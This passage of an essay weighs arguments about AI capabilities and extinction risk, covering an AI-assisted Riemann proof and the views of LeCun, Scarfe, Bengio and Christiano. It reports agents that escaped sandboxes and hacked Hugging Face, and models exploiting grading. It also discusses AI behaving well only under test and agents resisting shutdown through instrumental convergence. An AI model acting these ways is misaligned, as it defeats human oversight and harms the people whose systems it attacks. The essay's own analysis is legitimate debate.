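Less than six weeks after LeCun spoke in Seoul, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Williams describes 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

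Chollet had chosen prime numbers as his example of where interpolation fails. The proof does not contradict him on that point, since Claude worked with arguments about primes rather than guessing new primes from nearby ones. Such arguments can resemble known ones even though the primes themselves follow no smooth pattern. How well interpolation works on a subject may therefore depend heavily on how the subject is described.

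Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it shows much about AI in general. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit, writing that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Other results needed less guidance. In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's earlier article *New Math from OpenAI*.

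Marcus's other argument is stronger. He points out that Claude could check its steps with Lean and draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes much more broadly that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Both agree that checking was essential, but they disagree about how much else can be tested, and a proof in mathematics cannot settle that. Yudkowsky also notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of AI, so it was not picked afterward from the famous problems that turned out to be easy.

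The proof challenges the claim that networks only interpolate. A defender of that claim can reply that a long proof consists of small steps, each similar to a step in the training data. But if a chain of familiar steps counts as interpolation, then interpolation can produce a result that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 160 years, and saying that networks only interpolate no longer implies much of a limit on what they can do.

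### Sceptics on Scarfe's show

Jeremy Howard argued on MLST in March 2026 that LLMs can combine existing ideas in a vast number of ways but fail outside their training distribution. His research in 2018 helped to establish LLMs, and a model types about 90% of his new code. He said that in his own research he sees them go from clever to hopeless several times a day. One of his examples was a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude had written in Rust. Howard considered it a blend of Rust code and LLVM, a compiler project that features heavily in the training data. Claude's compiler repeated a design choice that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now regards as a mistake.

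The copied mistake is good evidence that Claude drew on LLVM in this case. Howard's general explanation is weaker. He compared an LLM to a curve that swings wildly beyond its data points, a picture LeCun had attacked in 2021 and on the same show in 2022. If the comparison were right, neural networks would also fail on ordinary new photographs. Calling a failure "out-of-distribution" afterwards does not explain it unless someone can identify in advance which problems are outside the training distribution.

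The show's descriptions have often been sceptical as well. In the notes for an episode that Scarfe hosted, Machine Learning Street Talk wrote that LLMs "still struggle with the logic of a second-grader", giving the addition of large numbers as an example. One guest, Andrew Dudzik of Google DeepMind, argued that models recognise patterns in numbers but lack the internal mechanism to carry a digit. Addition is hard to learn from similar examples because 999,998 + 1 changes one of the six digits, while 999,999 + 1 changes them all. But weakness in unaided arithmetic need not limit a system that can run a calculator or a proof checker. The episode covers whether to judge models with or without such tools.

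In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that current AI lacks fundamental creativity because of its limited ability to generalise into a new dimension. Suppose all the known points lie along one line, and their heights trace a half circle. They could belong to a dome, or to a tunnel with the same cross-section all the way along. Both shapes fit the data perfectly, so choosing the dome requires a preference that doesn't come from the data. Readers objected that Ord's examples work because a simpler shape in more dimensions lies behind the data. They added that the only method that always works, extending the known shape unchanged as in the tunnel, is dull.

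It is hard to say what a new dimension would be for an LLM. A new mathematical concept still uses familiar tokens, so the novelty would have to lie in a space of ideas that nobody has defined. A new concept in the Riemann proof would be a natural candidate, but two days after the announcement Marcus had not heard of any. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the full argument at 60,000 pages, with no paper explaining it. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has checked it by computer, and it gives people a better chance of finding out what ideas the proof contains.

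## LeCun's dismissal of AI doom and Scarfe's own scepticism

Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for Fortune and reports, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies his phrase "zero concerns" to extinction. But in the article itself and in Constantin's (2026) *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, the phrase refers to recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had intended, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July.

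LeCun blamed the developers. He told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", but that the sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

If he is right, nobody needs to suppose that the agents wanted to rebel. But AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, does not depend on rebellion. Many who hold it worry about systems that carry out a task in ways their developers neither wanted nor foresaw. Forlini notes that in the same week an OpenAI safety researcher named the labs' weak grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason why AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun makes the same diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion,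 which is reassuring only if somebody prevents such failures.

LeCun argues more broadly that present systems are not intelligent enough to threaten humanity and that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. He also argues that engineers can build safe objectives into future systems and that progress will be gradual enough for them to test what they build.

### Present systems and their successors

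Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* that LeCun called fears of extinction "preposterous" at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2023. Kahn also reported LeCun's prediction that LLMs were a passing fad. In a later interview with TIME, LeCun said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems".

LeCun has softened his view of LLMs. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he now calls them useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but still does not think they can lead to human-level intelligence. He gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt the same assessment in March 2026 (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*).

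But human-level intelligence may be the wrong threshold. A system that is superhuman at some coding tasks could break into computers while lacking the common sense of a house cat. LeCun is also trying to build what he says LLMs lack. Knees and Holtermann put the first financing round of AMI Labs, his world-model company, at 890 million euros. If LLMs are a dead end, the danger is further off than his opponents think, but it gets closer again if his own approach works, so this claim doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction.

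Hinton disagrees about the timing. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). The year's results in mathematics and software support him on the speed of progress, at least in those two fields, which LeCun himself treats as exceptions. They are much weaker evidence about machines that must act in the physical world.

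### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun had made his second claim years before the current dispute. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination. In their view, people have this drive because they descend from social animals that competed for rank and survival. Machines have no such ancestry, so they would acquire the drive only if someone gave it to them.

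Many believers in AI doom accept most of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. LeCun infers from the independence of intelligence and goals that a clever machine need not want power, while Bostrom infers that it need not want anything good for people either.

The disagreement is about what follows from having any goal. Suppose an agent's only task is to keep a website online. It has no interest in rank, but if someone is about to switch off its server, a plan that prevents this scores better than one that doesn't. Spare servers and extra passwords also help it keep the site online. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

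Bengio made an argument of this kind against LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in 2023. According to MLST, he said that machines would necessarily develop a desire for self-preservation. "Necessarily" is too strong, because an agent with a short task and no way to affect its own shutdown gains nothing by resisting it. The weaker claim that a capable agent with a long task and wide access benefits from resisting is enough to show that the absence of an inherited drive is little reassurance. The risk then depends on whether designers can keep the system from favouring plans that include resistance.

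### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun thinks they can, and his proposal uses the planning systems he prefers to LLMs. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that uses its world model to compare courses of action and picks the one with the lowest cost. The designers fix part of the cost function so that learning cannot change it. A guardrail is a part of the cost function that gives some outcomes a very high cost. If the predictions and costs are right, and a safe plan is available, the system will reject the dangerous ones. An LLM that has only learned from examples to refuse certain requests offers no such guarantee.

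Some guardrails are easy to write down, such as a speed limit for a robot arm. "Don't harm anyone" is harder, because no short formula identifies harm in a camera image or a paragraph of text. A network would probably have to learn to recognise it, and the world model that predicts the consequences is also a learned network. Both networks would then have to work in situations unlike their training data.

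The output of the two-unit network described earlier keeps falling beyond its training data. Suppose that output were an estimate of harm, and a planner had to choose the action between 0 and 1,000 with the lowest estimate. It would choose 1,000, about which the training data contain no information. A new photograph triggers a network's errors only by chance, but a search for the lowest estimated harm leads towards any error that makes a bad plan look good. Designers can restrict the search to familiar actions, but this gives up some of the ability to handle new situations, which was LeCun's reason for wanting a planner.

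Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, worries about a similar failure in today's models. He told the audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he reasons that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. This explains only part of how a takeover could happen. A model that cheats on a test would still need the ability and access to take control, and people would have to fail to stop it.

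LeCun could answer that Christiano is describing the kind of system LeCun himself advises against. But companies are already giving LLM agents real tasks, and a guardrail in a machine nobody has built yet does not protect anyone from those agents.

### The comparison with jets

In the TIME interview, LeCun attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that a slightly faulty superintelligence would take over the world as soon as someone switched it on. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, and fly a thousand people across the ocean. Real engineers spent decades on improvements, and he expects AI to develop the same way, with failures small enough to learn from.

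The incidents of 2026 support him to some extent. The agents' escape gave warning before any catastrophe, and developers can now build better sandboxes. The comparison with jets is weaker in two other respects. An AI system might behave well only when it recognises a test, whereas a jet does not behave differently because engineers are watching it. (An episode of *Machine Learning Street Talk* from July 2026 is called *How Researchers Test AI for Hidden Goals*.) People can also ground a fleet after a crash, but they could not correct the mistake if an AI system gained lasting control over them. Gradual progress helps only if the small failures are similar enough to the large one to teach engineers how to avoid it.

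The comparison also assumes competent builders. LeCun himself describes AI labs that don't understand cybersecurity, which is evidence against that assumption, at least for now. He may believe that commercial pressure or regulation will force them to improve, as it did in aviation, but the physics of jet engines doesn't support that prediction about institutions.

LeCun has a harsher explanation for why so many people inside the labs disagree with him. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism (EA), a movement much concerned with risks from AI. He called EA "super toxic" and said that its followers in the labs suffer from "paranoia". He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "completely deluded", and noted that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of a large EA-aligned funder. Amodei has denied being a follower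 of EA.

Social ties may help explain how a belief spread, but they are not evidence that it is false. LeCun has his own commercial interest, since AMI Labs is selling an alternative to the LLMs that Anthropic makes. His remark that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" also counts against the common suspicion that company leaders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products.

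### Scarfe on the Munk Debate

The debate in which Bengio opposed LeCun took place on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate.

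Scarfe discussed the speakers' arguments afterwards with David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative deep learning. According to MLST's notes, they found the case for an existential threat largely speculative. Tegmark had said that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius", but they thought he offered no credible mechanism by which it would lead to extinction. They saw no evidence that current systems were developing the desire for self-preservation that Bengio predicted. They agreed most with Mitchell, who wanted discussion of risk to start from evidence about existing AI.

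They were also dissatisfied with LeCun. They accepted his point that AI was still narrow and far from human-level intelligence, but found his statements too broad because he had not described current limitations in enough detail or explained why superintelligence would not emerge soon. Scarfe complained that without such details the discussion descended into "philosophy". By that standard, LeCun's later assurance to TIME that a sudden takeover is "not the way it will work" is also speculation, since it is about machines that do not exist.

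Scarfe and Foster's demand for evidence is reasonable for a confident forecast, but it does not fully address the motion. They concluded that no speaker had shown that today's AI poses an existential threat, but the motion was about research and development, which includes what today's AI may lead to. They also did not dispute that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, and asked how and when. Nobody can observe a future system, so accepting only present systems as evidence would mean dismissing a true warning along with the false ones. The better objection is that Tegmark gave no mechanism, because people making claims about the future can still spell out the steps, and critics can then examine each one.

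### Scarfe on goals and agency

Scarfe gave a deeper reason for his doubts in an essay for the show's Substack newsletter around the start of 2024. He argued that goals are an "instrumental fiction", a description people use to make sense of behaviour, and need not exist as separate parts inside an agent. On this view, because several lineages separately evolved a crab-like body, an observer may say that evolution "wanted" to produce crabs, but no plan for a crab existed. He also held that language models have no agency of their own and depend on the people who use them.

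He applied this to AI doom, arguing that if goals and intelligence both emerge from complicated physical processes, they are probably "entangled in an extremely complex fashion", and a designer cannot choose a machine's level of intelligence and its goals independently. This directly challenges Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It also puts Scarfe at odds with LeCun, who treats intelligence and the drive to dominate as separable in his second claim, and whose guardrails require engineers to write down a machine's objectives. Scarfe doubted that modelling goals explicitly would produce general intelligence.

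His argument makes it seem less likely that a superintelligence would pursue a single absurd aim such as making paper clips, but it does less to show that AI isn't dangerous. A chess program has no desire to win in any human sense, yet anyone who plays it should expect to lose pieces. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a website does the same damage whether its goal is real or just a useful fiction for predicting what it will do next. And if goals are hard to separate from the rest of a system, they may be harder to control than LeCun thinks.

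Scarfe doesn't only invite guests who share his opinions. In May 2023, before the Munk Debate, he and his co-host Keith Duggar interviewed the AI safety advocate Robert Miles for Machine Learning Street Talk's *There is a good chance this kills everyone* (2023). They discussed the orthogonality thesis, whether people talk about machines too much as if they were human, and criticism of the communities that work on extinction risk. In 2024 the show interviewed a sceptic, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. The notes to MLST's *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?* describe a dilemma for governments. By the time there is concrete evidence of the risk, it may be too late to act, but governments must set priorities, and they don't spend much effort preparing for alien invasions. The possibility that evidence will come too late is a good objection to the standard of evidence Scarfe and Foster had applied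 a year earlier.

Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan argue that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Scarfe made a related objection in 2023, that the debaters discussed possibilities without evidence of how probable they were. Better evidence could therefore change his mind.

Whether it has done so is unclear. In 2025 and 2026 the show ran long interviews with people who take the danger very seriously, such as Connor Leahy, Dan Hendrycks and Daniel Kokotajlo, and with sceptics such as Adam Becker. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025) suggest that the people building AI "might be the biggest threat of all", which is far from the language of 2023. But they advertise a debate between three guests and do not establish the host's view. Scarfe's position of 2023 and early 2024 is therefore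 the latest we can attribute to him with confidence.

### What extrapolation has to do with danger

LeCun's convex hull argument rules out the claim that neural networks only interpolate, if "interpolate" has its geometric meaning. He therefore cannot consistently dismiss AI doom by arguing that networks are harmless because they only interpolate and so cannot do anything really new. His four claims don't include that argument. Extrapolating in the geometric sense doesn't make a network dangerous either, since a harmless network that reads handwritten digits extrapolates on practically every new digit.

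The first step is harder to refute if interpolation has Chollet's meaning, but the argument still fails because harm does not require novelty. A burglar can rob a house with centuries-old techniques. An agent may do great damage by combining known attacks on computers in a suitable order, using only ideas in its training data.

This matters more for Scarfe than for LeCun. Around the time of his essay, Scarfe wrote that it was "preposterous" to think that adding a search with a predefined goal to an LLM would create new knowledge. "The mistake is to confuse recombinations with new knowledge", he explained. He did not use the word "interpolate", but his objection is close to the complaint that networks merely interpolate, which LeCun had attacked as Scarfe's guest two years earlier.

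The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a severe test of that claim, because an LLM working towards a fixed goal helped establish something nobody had known. Scarfe could reserve "new knowledge" for new concepts, but then his claim, like the claim that networks only interpolate, would no longer imply a limit on what such systems can achieve or what harm they can do.

His view that language models have no agency without a person has also become harder to apply. People gave OpenAI's agents their task, but according to Forlini the agents hacked Hugging Face autonomously. Such systems may still lack what he and Foster listed as missing in 2023, including a body, emotions and common sense, but the hack required none of these. But recent systems have not overturned his objection to Tegmark. A break-in at a website is far from human extinction, and people who predict extinction still have to explain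 how one would lead to the other.
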